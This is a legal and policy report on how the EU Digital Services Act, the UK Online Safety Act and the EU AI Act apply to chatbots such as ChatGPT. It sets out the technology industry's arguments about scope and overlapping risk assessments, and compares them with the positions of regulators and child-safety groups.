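# OpenAI's and the tech industry's arguments against applying platform safety laws to chatbots

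## What platform safety laws cover, and why chatbots are hard to place

Platform safety laws require online services to assess and reduce the harm caused by their content and features. The two discussed here are the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. The DSA became law in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Online Safety Act became law a year later, but the bill behind it also predated ChatGPT. Since 2024, OpenAI and the tech industry's trade bodies have made arguments about how far these laws should apply to chatbots and which rules would suit chatbots better. OpenAI reports EU user numbers under the DSA only for ChatGPT's search function, so much of the dispute is about how much of the product the law covers.

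Both laws grew out of an older idea that a company carrying other people's words is in a different position from the person who wrote them. A newspaper is responsible for its articles, but a company that runs a forum did not write the posts and mostly has not read them. If the law treated the company as their author, the company would have to check every post before it went up. EU law has shielded such companies since 2000, and the DSA kept that protection but added duties.

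### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies only to "intermediary services", which it divides into three types. A "mere conduit" transmits information that a user provides, or gives access to a network, as a broadband company does. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies to make that transmission faster. A "hosting" service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. In all three, the information comes from somebody other than the company. Article 2(2) excludes any service that is not an intermediary service, even if it reaches its customers through one.

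An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads what it stores to the public at the user's request. Social networks and marketplaces are typical examples. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, which excludes email and private messages. A minor side feature does not make a service a platform, and legislators give the comments section of an online newspaper as an example.

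Search engines have a separate definition, in Article 3(j), and its elements need separate treatment because chatbots meet some of them more easily than others:

- The service must be an intermediary service.
- Users must be able to enter queries on any subject, as a keyword, a voice request, a phrase "or other input". A chatbot prompt passes without difficulty.
- The queries must serve to search "in principle, all websites", or all those in a particular language. The search box of a single shop fails here. Toni Lorente and Kathrin Gardhouse of The Future Society, a think tank, argue that "in principle" leaves room for paywalls and for sites that opt out. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.
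- The service must return results "in any format" in which the user can find information related to the request. The definition does not mention links.

The first element causes the most trouble, and it was unclear even before anyone tried to apply it to chatbots. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but the list of three intermediary services does not include search engines. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to list them separately and give them the same protection as caching services, but the final text does not include that wording. Recital 28, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, names search engines among the services that can benefit from the legal shield, but only "to the extent that" they qualify as one of the three types. Lorente and Gardhouse think that search engines are hosting services because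 they store users' queries, but acknowledge that scholars have reached no consensus.

The DSA's liability exemption covers illegal content that an intermediary's users supply, on conditions that vary with the type of service. A hosting company must not know of the illegal content, or must quickly remove it or block access once it knows. A conduit must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. A caching service must not modify the information either. The DSA also forbids governments to impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor all content.

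Under recital 18, a company does not get this protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information, or if it provides the information itself. Even without the protection, a company is liable only if another law, such as defamation or consumer protection law, makes it liable.

The DSA's duties come in tiers. Every intermediary must publish its terms and name a contact point. Hosting services must also let people report illegal content, and platforms have further duties. The heaviest tier applies to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Providers of platforms and search engines publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission, the EU's executive, then designates the services that reach the threshold, using other information if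 a provider reports nothing.

The definition of a user depends on the type of service. For a search engine, a user is someone who has submitted a query and seen "information indexed and presented on its online interface". The word "indexed" appears in this counting rule but not in Article 3(j), so lawyers can argue about how the rule applies to a service that writes its answers.

Four months after the Commission notifies the provider, the extra duties begin. The provider must assess the systemic risks of its service, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society. The list covers:

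- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights;
- effects on elections, civic debate and public security;
- effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.

The provider must repeat the risk assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing the service's design, testing its algorithms or checking users' ages. It must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. Regulators can demand data, and vetted researchers can get data to study systemic risks when the national regulator makes a reasoned request on their behalf. A service that carries advertising must keep each advertisement in a public, searchable repository until a year after it last ran, along with who paid for it and which groups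 it targeted.

The Commission can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches, and up to 1% for giving misleading or incomplete answers to the Commission's enquiries.

In the risk assessment, the provider must look at risks that stem from "the design or functioning" of the service as well as from its use. That phrase does not limit the assessment to content that other people wrote, which matters a good deal for chatbots. A service has to be an intermediary for the regime to cover it, but once it is covered, its provider must assess risks beyond those that come from acting as an intermediary.

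In its 2025 report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, the European Commission concluded that the existing definitions can keep up with technology and that AI-based services may count as platforms or search engines. It added that, because of generative AI, this conclusion may need to be revisited in the evaluation due by November 2027. At the time of the report, the Commission had adopted 23 designation decisions for platforms and two for search engines. In August 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, calling it "a hybrid service" in a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

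### The Online Safety Act and the AI Act

The UK's *Online Safety Act* (2023) defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows this, even if nobody has shared anything and however small a part of the service such content makes up. A search service is one that is or includes a search engine, which is roughly something that lets a person search more than one website or database. The law firm Winston Taylor calls this definition "somewhat circular" in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026). A user-to-user service that includes a public search engine is a "combined service" and has both sets of duties.

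The Act covers a service if it has a significant number of British users or targets them, or if people can use it in Britain and its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. It has no equivalent of the 45 million threshold for entry. It exempts services whose only user content is email, text messages or comments on the provider's own material.

Pornography has its own rule, which departs from the pattern by covering pornographic content that the provider itself, or somebody acting for it, publishes on a service. The rule requires age checks effective enough that children cannot normally see the material. Ofcom, the regulator, reads the rule as covering generative AI tools that can produce pornography.

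The third law in the dispute, the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulates AI directly. Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts its binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that make up most of what regulators elsewhere have produced. The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It sorts general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT, by capability. Providers must document all of these models, with some relief for open-source ones. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic risk", which in this law means large-scale harm from a model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this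 top group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk rules among other changes.

### One answer from three suppliers

Suppose a tenant in Dublin pastes a letter from her landlord into ChatGPT and asks whether he may keep her deposit. ChatGPT searches the web, and its answer recounts the letter, summarises and links to a housing charity's page, and adds several sentences of advice that appear in neither. If the answer also falsely states that the landlord has a conviction for fraud, who supplied that statement?

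If the text was in the prompt, the tenant provided it. OpenAI stores her prompt in her chat history, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this storage fits the definition of hosting. On that view, the hosting exemption covers OpenAI for keeping the text until it learns that the text is illegal. But nobody else sees the conversation, so it is not platform content, and it is hard to call it user-to-user content in Britain. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up themselves and can offer to others, look much more like platform content.

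If the statement was on the charity's page, a third party supplied it and ChatGPT found it, which is what search engines do. Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act describes nearly the same case, in which a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites may be providing an online search engine. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own. ChatGPT fits the search engine category more easily than it fits the exemption, because conduits and caching services must leave information unchanged and a summary modifies it almost by definition. Winston Taylor also questions whether, under British law, a chatbot company controls a search engine if it gets its results from another firm's search engine. OpenAI uses outside search providers.

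OpenAI's model, rather than the tenant or the charity, composed the advice, so on a plain reading of recital 18 the exemption does not cover it. A service that only composed text could fairly claim to fall outside the DSA altogether, because it would carry nobody else's information. But this advice came as part of the response to a web search, and Article 3(j) allows results "in any format". The argument for calling the advice a search result would be much weaker if the model had written the same sentences without searching. ChatGPT can start a search without being asked, so a user may not notice whether her answer involved one.

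British law classifies the same text differently. According to Winston Taylor's analysis, what a provider's own chatbot writes is not user-generated content, so a user-to-user service's duties to act against harmful content do not apply to it. A search service's duties might apply, because the Act defines search results as what the engine presents in response to a request, whether or not a third party wrote it. If the tenant copies the advice into a public forum, it becomes her content there, because the Act treats material that a user makes with an automated tool as the user's own.

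Some companies already mix their own offerings with other people's. Zalando, a fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside that of other traders, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld its designation as a very large platform. Where a company offers several services, the DSA applies to the ones within its scope. Each item on a shopping site has a seller, so it is possible in principle to separate the retailer's own sales from those of other traders, but a single sentence in the chatbot's answer to the tenant may blend her letter, the charity's page and the model's own phrasing.

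The liability exemption applies to particular pieces of content, while the duties apply to services. A company could therefore have to carry out the full risk assessment for ChatGPT without being exempt from liability for anything the model writes. A company that argues it is not an intermediary because the chatbot's text is its own also gives up the exemption for that text.

The dispute between the industry and the regulators raises three questions. The first is whether a chatbot is a platform, meaning a service that carries content between its users. The second is whether it is a search engine and, if so, whether the whole product counts as one or only the answers that draw on a web search. The third is whether covering it under a platform safety law would repeat what the AI Act already requires.

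## The United Kingdom from 2024: Ofcom's reading of the law and the industry's response

In a letter on 8 November 2024, Ofcom first set out how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots, after several incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. A week before the letter, Ofcom learned that users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

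Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) described four features that bring a chatbot within the Act:

- **Sharing.** The service is user-to-user if people can share the chatbot's output with each other, for example in a group chat where several of them talk to the chatbot.
- **User-made chatbots.** A service is also user-to-user if people can create their own chatbots there and offer them to others. Ofcom treats everything those chatbots produce as user-generated content.
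- **Search.** A chatbot that draws on live web results counts as a search service. Ofcom gave the example of one that answers a health question from advice websites and patient forums.
- **Pornography.** A tool that can generate pornographic material brings in the Act's age-check rule.

Ofcom treats a user-made chatbot's replies as content from the user who created it, even if that user wrote only a short description of the character and the company's model wrote every reply. On this reading, the Act covers a teenager's conversation alone with that character, but it might not cover the same conversation with the company's own chatbot.

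Ofcom's explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (18 December 2025) says that a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. ChatGPT searches the web, so it is not exempt. According to the law firm CMS, a companion app such as Replika, which offers users an artificial friend but no contact with each other, may well be exempt. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament.

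Early in 2026, a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, exposed the gap. People had used Grok to make sexualised images without consent, mostly of women and children. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reported that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the chatbot's part in this. X is plainly a user-to-user service, and images that people post there are regulated content. But RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Ofcom as saying that images a chatbot creates "without it searching the internet are not generally in scope".

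Ofcom looked at how an image was produced and where it went, and did not treat everything inside a regulated service as regulated. If it took the same approach to ChatGPT, a reply produced without a search could fall outside the search duties, even though ChatGPT's search function is covered.

### Is a private conversation user-to-user?

The argument that a chatbot is not a user-to-user service rests on the Act's definition, which requires a second user. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the other party is software that the company runs. This reading of the statute is hard to fault.

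Ofcom and the government both accept this argument, and lawyers at CMS and RPC describe the law in the same way. OpenAI does not make the argument in its public statements on the Act. Companies also disagree about the Act's scope. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a member of the House of Lords complains, without naming any companies, that some call generative AI a search service, and therefore fully covered by the Act, while others argue the opposite.

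The argument is also narrower than it may seem. If a service has a sharing function, the company cannot rely on the argument merely because most users chat alone. The argument also does not exempt a service from the separate rules on search and pornography. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's July response to a consultation on children's online lives, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said that most of the chatbots children use most were already in scope. It did not say how much of what those chatbots write is in scope, which is the harder question for ChatGPT.

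Child-safety groups argue for changing the law rather than reading it differently. In its *Growing up in the online world consultation response*, the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, lists AI chatbots alongside social media, gaming and messaging as places where young people face "preventable harm". Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, wants a new Online Safety Act that makes product safety a condition of doing business in Britain. If the law treated a chatbot as a product that might be dangerous, it would not matter whether a second user was involved. Other child-protection organisations ask for regulation of chatbots and companion services in *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026), published by the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet.

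Eight in 10 children in the UK now use AI chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts use among adults at two thirds and reports that both groups turn to chatbots for companionship. These figures measure use, not harm, but they make it harder to defend a legal boundary that depends on whether a chatbot searches the web.

### New powers in 2026

In February 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's illegal content duties (UK government, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*, 2026). Burrows welcomed this as a "downpayment". Ministers then added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

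The clause added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the section lets the Secretary of State make regulations that bring unregulated generative AI services into the Act's scope. The section does not itself regulate any chatbot. The regulations can impose duties concerning illegal AI-generated content and the use of these services to commit "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual abuse. Ministers can copy the Act's existing duties or write similar ones, exempt some kinds of service and set thresholds. They can also cover foreign services that people in Britain can use, if illegal AI-generated content poses a material risk of significant harm to those users.

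The government said some chatbots had escaped regulation because of "certain technicalities" in how they operate. It accepted that chatbots work differently from search engines and social media and need "more tailored duties", but said it did not yet have the evidence to write those duties into the bill. The government therefore conceded much of the case for separate treatment, although the tailored rules would be part of the Online Safety Act and Ofcom would enforce them.

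Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said tailoring would add complexity to a law that was already too prescriptive. Other critics thought the power was too narrow, too broad, or both. In the Lords on 18 March, Baroness Kidron objected that the clause did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. She also pointed out that a child who comes to harm has nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person.

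Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, explained to Yan why the clause is narrow. A clause in a crime bill has to concern crime, but chatbots also raise problems of addiction and mental health, so "you end up with a partial solution". She also objected that regulations under the clause can rewrite parts of the Act, while Parliament can only accept or reject them as a whole. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, was less worried, because the powers "are tied to specific harms". Both points seem right, since the power is limited in subject but leaves ministers wide discretion over who has to do what.

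The Lords also voted for much tougher amendments, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. RPC expected the government to resist them because it preferred regulation. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* confirms that the final Act contains the power to make regulations. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the Act also creates a chatbot offence. In July, when DSIT described its plans for closing the loophole, it mentioned only the powers.

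### What techUK and OpenAI asked for

The government's consultation on children's online lives ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026 and drew more than 116,000 responses. DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the organisations that responded, as well as the trade bodies techUK and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. DSIT summarised their views without attributing them to individual organisations. Industry respondents wanted rules "tightly targeted at higher-risk chatbot services" and warned that a broad legal definition of a chatbot could discourage innovation and testing. Civil society groups wanted the rules to cover chatbots comprehensively and to require risk assessments.

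OpenAI's response does not appear to be public, so it is unclear which of the industry's points the company made. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has responded to any of Ofcom's own consultations on the Act.

techUK, which represents technology companies in Britain, did publish its position. In techUK's *Children Online* (2026), it called an extension of the Act to chatbots outside its scope "in principle, reasonable". It wanted the new obligations to cover companion services only, and to exclude AI features embedded in other products. It gave the example of a tutoring tool inside a school platform, which it considered categorically different from a chatbot that simulates emotional intimacy. Lawmakers should ask, in its view, whether a service encourages strong attachment, whether it personalises its replies in ways that deepen dependence, and whether children use it when they are already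 vulnerable.

These are sensible questions, but they do not clearly support techUK's conclusion. In the same paper, techUK argues that rules should follow a service's features and not its label, and "companion service" is a label. ChatGPT is a general assistant, yet a lonely teenager can use it as a companion. It would probably fall outside techUK's proposed boundary, even though techUK's own questions might show that it needs new duties. The paper also deals with children and emotional dependence, so it gives no reason to exempt an image generator from duties on illegal content, and illegal content was the problem with Grok.

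techUK was not asking for a separate law. Its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, told DIGIT, a technology news site, that the Online Safety Act was the foundation "we should be strengthening, not bypassing".

OpenAI put more weight on regulating AI separately. Its *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (May 2026) names the Online Safety Act as one of the laws already shaping protection for young people, and proposes to build on it with "more targeted" youth-safety rules for AI in the EU and the UK. It also asks lawmakers to keep a "clear legal distinction" between AI tools and digital services with different designs, goals and risks. OpenAI justifies this distinction by arguing that social media was built to capture attention, whereas AI is a tool for learning and creating.

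The blueprint weakens that contrast. In it, OpenAI asks for a ban on manipulative design aimed at minors and says AI systems should not intentionally encourage emotional overreliance or "compulsive engagement". These proposals suggest that capturing attention is a problem for AI systems as well as social media.

But OpenAI is not using the one-to-one argument to avoid all regulation. It wants the law to make AI companies:

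- apply stronger protections whenever they cannot tell whether a user is an adult;
- design their systems so that they do not produce graphic sexual or violent material for children;
- offer parental controls, and by default notify parents with linked accounts if their teenager expresses suicidal intent;
- provide break reminders and direct users in distress to helplines, where the risk justifies it.

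All of these would apply to a private conversation with no search and no other user, which the current Act often does not cover. So for minors, OpenAI's proposals go further than existing law in some respects. They do not cover illegal content that adults see or generate, and do not specify fines or a regulator.

OpenAI's clearest statement on the existing law is its policy page *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated on 29 July 2026. OpenAI says there that it is "committed to complying" and that the Act imposes duties on providers of regulated services. It describes automated systems for detecting illegal content, offers British users a complaints form and aims to review complaints within ten business days. OpenAI does not specify which of its products the Act regulates. It singles out only ChatGPT Search, where it undertakes to protect users from illegal or harmful results. OpenAI therefore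 accepts that the Act applies to the company, without accepting that it applies to everything ChatGPT writes.

### The law at the end of 2026

In its July response, DSIT gave the industry some of what it wanted. It said that chatbots typically used in business or customer service would be exempt from its new measures for children, but it did not limit those measures to companion services. Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on all users under 18, which is stricter than the reminders OpenAI had suggested. Services that mainly offer sexualised content will have to keep under-18s out, and other chatbots will not be allowed to offer children sexual role-play. DSIT also promised to act "swiftly" to close the loophole on illegal content.

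It left the definition of a chatbot to later regulations, so the industry's worry about broad definitions remains unresolved. That worry has a serious legal basis. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, argues that companies must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them. He was writing about the Act in general, but his argument applies with some force to a duty whose scope nobody has yet defined.

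The government has changed since the consultation, and online safety now belongs to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Its Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy, announced her next steps on 8 September. The statement recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) covered blocking nude images on children's phones and in apps, and did not mention chatbots. On 9 November, Smith still described bringing AI services into scope in their own right as a plan. A week later, Murray told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) that the Act places duties on "user-to-user and search services", the same two categories Ofcom had applied to chatbots in 2024.

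## The case against overlapping rules, 2025 to 2026

The dispute in Britain has mostly been about what kind of service a chatbot is, but in Brussels companies have complained more about the number of laws. Alongside the DSA and the AI Act, the EU has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and many newer digital laws, so a company may have to assess the same risk separately for several regulators. Applied to chatbots, the argument would be roughly that a second risk assessment under the DSA costs money without making anyone safer, because the AI Act already requires OpenAI to assess the risks of the models behind ChatGPT.

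The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to find a company that makes it explicitly. Between October 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI, Meta and the trade body CCIA Europe all objected to overlapping rules. OpenAI did not specify which laws it meant, and the other two mostly meant laws other than the DSA.

### What the companies asked for

The Commission was working on both the Digital Omnibus and the Digital Fitness Check at the time. The Omnibus, which it proposed on 19 November 2025, was a set of quick amendments to reduce the burden of existing digital laws, including the AI Act. The Fitness Check is a slower review of how all these laws work together.

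Meta (2025), which owns Facebook and Instagram and has its own chatbot, answered the call for evidence on the Omnibus on 14 October. It wanted the Commission to pause the AI Act and delete the chapter on general-purpose models. The first flaw it listed in that chapter was duplication. The Act imposes duties on the company that trains a model and again on companies that build or use products based on it, which Meta argued creates two sets of paperwork without a better outcome for the public. Meta would regulate only the products, because it thinks the most immediate risks come from how people use AI. It argued that a huge translation model poses little danger, while a small model trained for influence operations could do a lot of harm. For AI-related harms in general, it pointed to existing law on data protection, consumer protection, competition and safety in particular sectors.

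Meta's example is a fair criticism of measuring risk by computing power, although the Act lets a provider argue that its large model is harmless and lets the Commission add smaller models to the top group. But the argument also weakens the case for keeping chatbots out of the DSA. If harm depends on the product and its users, the right kind of law is one that makes companies assess both, as the DSA does.

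OpenAI answered the same call for evidence. Its later Blueprint links to the response on the Commission's consultation site, but the link did not open, so it is unclear what OpenAI asked for in October.

OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), published in January, is mainly about getting Europeans to use AI more. Its section on regulation is milder than Meta's submission. OpenAI warned that overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty could divert resources from safety. It wanted any new law to "meet a high bar" by filling a clearly identified gap, and it proposed a one-year mission to align all definitions, taxonomies and thresholds across the EU's digital laws. The Blueprint gives no example of two laws that overlap and never mentions the DSA.

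Aligning the DSA and the AI Act would be difficult. "Systemic risk" is an obvious candidate for alignment, since the two laws use the term for different things. But the DSA's threshold is based on users and the AI Act's on computing operations, so no single number could replace both. A shared definition would either broaden the AI Act to cover the everyday harms of social media or narrow the DSA to the dangers of very capable models. Alignment would work better for things like reporting forms, where the differences serve no purpose.

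In *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), also from January, CCIA Europe made more specific proposals. It wanted companies to be able to reuse a data protection assessment under the GDPR as the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. It also wanted compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, to count as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems. It did not list the DSA among the overlaps.

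In March, CCIA Europe's *Moving beyond surface-level simplification of the EU digital rulebook* (2026) turned this into a general method, "assess-once-comply-many". A company would assess a system once, using a common template with additions where a particular law requires them, and regulators under the other laws would accept the result. The trade body proposed this for the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps. Elsewhere, the submission did name the AI Act among the laws whose overlap with the DSA causes trouble, but the examples it gave there concerned video services, advertising and traders' contact details.

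Meta (2026) sent its own Fitness Check response on 11 March. It called for a moratorium on all new digital legislation and again for a pause in the AI Act. Meta had previously wanted the Act's chapter on general-purpose models removed, but now asked the EU to "reconsider" it. Meta said the chapter overlapped with the GDPR and copyright law.

### Three companies' worth of complaints, and no agreed law

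The industry disagrees about which law it would prefer. OpenAI says it was the first American AI company to sign the AI Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Meta refused to sign the code and wants the underlying duties removed. CCIA Europe would keep the AI Act but raise its computing threshold, and wants a moratorium only on new AI-specific laws that apply across sectors. It argues that the DSA is an adequate general framework for online safety, and wants the EU to merge its separate rules on terrorist content into the DSA.

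Even Meta's moratorium has an exception. Meta wants a new, targeted law to quickly set an EU-wide age below which teenagers would need a parent's approval to use apps.

None of these documents argues for or against applying the DSA to chatbots. In January, CCIA Europe mentioned chatbots once, to say that the AI Act should not treat one as high-risk merely because it can read facial expressions in pictures. Its March submission does not mention them. Meta cited its own chatbot as an example of a product that reached Europe late, but its chapter on the DSA covers dispute settlement, the organisations that report illegal content, researchers' access to data and transparency reports. Companies may well have raised the issue with the Commission in private, but in public they have left others to apply their general complaint about overlapping rules to chatbots.

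The Commission has conceded part of the general complaint. Meta cites the Commission's November 2025 report on how the DSA interacts with other laws as finding that enforcement "diverges across legislation" and that stakeholders most often raised problems with fragmented obligations, inconsistent enforcement and unclear priorities among rules. CCIA Europe cites the same report as finding that the separate rules on terrorist content and the proposed rules on child sexual abuse material are among the most significant sources of duplication. Neither mentions the report's conclusion that AI-based services may fit the DSA's existing definitions.

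There is little evidence of what the overlap costs a chatbot company. Meta cites a European Investment Bank survey in which 86% of EU firms employed staff to deal with regulation, at a cost of about 1.1% of turnover, but those figures cover compliance in general. Meta also blames regulatory uncertainty for delaying its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months. The assistant launched there in March 2025, five months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so Meta cannot have spent the delay carrying out two risk assessments.

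### The two risk assessments compared

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are the most likely to be duplicated. They appear in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA and in Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of the most capable models. The code of practice gives the details of the Article 55 duties.

| | DSA | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider assesses | A very large service, including its design and how people use it | A model, including its capabilities and the risks of releasing it |
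| Risks it must always cover | Illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; health, minors and well-being | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Timing | Every year, and before critical new features | Before release, with updates afterwards |
| Outside scrutiny | A yearly independent audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; no yearly audit |
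| Publication | Risk assessment and audit reports | A report to the regulator, and a public summary where needed |
| Enforcer | The Commission | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The requirements partly overlap. The code requires OpenAI to examine whether its model could manipulate large numbers of people, for instance by tailoring falsehoods to individual voters. The DSA requires it to examine how ChatGPT's search function could affect elections. The same experiments could supply evidence for both, and running them twice would be wasteful. But the DSA assessment must also cover things that a test of the model would miss, such as which news sites the search function favours and what it shows on polling day. Article 55 also requires the provider to protect the model against theft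 and report serious incidents, duties with no close equivalent in the DSA's risk rules.

The method CCIA Europe proposed for other laws would work well for this kind of overlap. OpenAI could test the model once, use the results in both reports and add whatever else each law requires. CCIA Europe already wants something similar for child sexual abuse material, where it thinks a DSA risk assessment should satisfy the equivalent duty in the proposed new law. The overlap is a good reason to let companies reuse their work, but it doesn't justify exempting chatbots from either law.

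The lists of risks also differ in emphasis. Daniel Leufer, a digital rights policy analyst, objects that the guidance on the AI Act favours catastrophic risks over fundamental rights. The structure of the code largely supports his objection. Signatories must assess its four named risks every time, but discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and public mental health are only examples of what they should consider when they look for further risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include effects on fundamental rights, however, and other parts of the Act deal with rights more directly. The Commission could also address Leufer's objection by having the code rewritten, without involving the DSA. But under the current code, a company that assesses discrimination or privacy under the DSA is probably repeating little of the work the code required.

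OpenAI's Blueprint and CCIA Europe's two papers do not answer this objection. Meta criticised the model rules on different grounds, calling them "safety theater" that produces documents without making anyone safer. If Meta is right, the model rules are a poor substitute for the DSA's rules.

### A teenager who depends on a chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old in Lisbon talks to ChatGPT for several hours every night. It draws on their earlier conversations and replies warmly. He stops seeing his friends and cannot sleep without talking to it first. He almost never asks anything that requires a web search.

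Under the AI Act, OpenAI must assess the model the boy is talking to, but emotional dependence is not one of the code's four named risks. The nearest is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that is merely pleasant to talk to hardly fits that description. OpenAI could identify dependence as a further risk, since public mental health is one of the code's examples, but it would have to conclude that the risk was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and large enough to matter across the EU. Much of the boy's problem may come from product decisions, such as how much ChatGPT remembers and whether it ever suggests a break. If he came to serious harm and the model had played a part, OpenAI might have to report an incident, but only after the harm had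 occurred.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age and distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend this effect. But a regulator would have to prove each element, and the ban does not require OpenAI to look for teenagers in difficulty. The Act also contains a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but this does not help a teenager who already knows.

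The DSA describes his situation much better. Its list of risks includes effects on minors and on mental well-being, and recital 83 mentions interface designs that may encourage behavioural addiction. Parental controls are among the measures it suggests.

The European Commission's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is for "ChatGPT search", so it may not apply to most conversations of a user who rarely searches. OpenAI could argue that its DSA assessment need not cover those conversations.

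The two laws therefore barely overlap in this case. The AI Act covers the model in all his conversations but does not clearly require OpenAI to look for dependence, which the DSA does require of a provider, though perhaps not in conversations like his. OpenAI wants new laws to address clearly identified gaps, and this looks like one. In the same Blueprint, it recommends that policymakers require providers to demonstrate "real-world protections", including parental controls. These would help him more than another document about the model.

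### Recital 118 and the question of which law gives way

The EU's legislators foresaw some overlap between the two laws. Recital 118 of the AI Act states that when a company builds an AI system or model into a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk management rules apply to it. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

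For example, if OpenAI properly assessed and reduced the risk that ChatGPT's search function would mislead voters, the AI Office would presume that it had also met the matching duty under the AI Act. But if tests showed that the underlying model could help somebody break into a power grid's computers, OpenAI probably could not rely on its work for the DSA and would have to deal with that risk under Article 55 of the AI Act.

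The recital is close to CCIA Europe's idea of assessing once and complying many times. It allows an assessment under the DSA to count towards the AI Act, but nothing in it allows an assessment under the AI Act to replace one under the DSA. A company therefore cannot use the recital to argue that the AI Act makes the DSA unnecessary. Designation under the DSA could instead reduce the company's work under the AI Act.

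The recital is not binding on its own, and no article of the Act repeats its presumption. It also does not specify which duties "correspond". An assessment of a search service could hardly show that OpenAI had protected its models against theft or dealt with the risks of models it sells to other developers. Still, it is odd that neither OpenAI's Blueprint nor CCIA Europe's papers mention the recital, since it already offers part of what the two organisations are asking for.

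The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 also addressed the complaint about the number of enforcers. The Commission's AI Office would enforce the AI Act's rules for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets the first condition, and its search function now meets the second. OpenAI would therefore deal mainly with the Commission under both laws, instead of with a different national authority in each country. CCIA Europe welcomed the idea but wanted companies to be able to choose a different body for any checks required before a product goes on sale.

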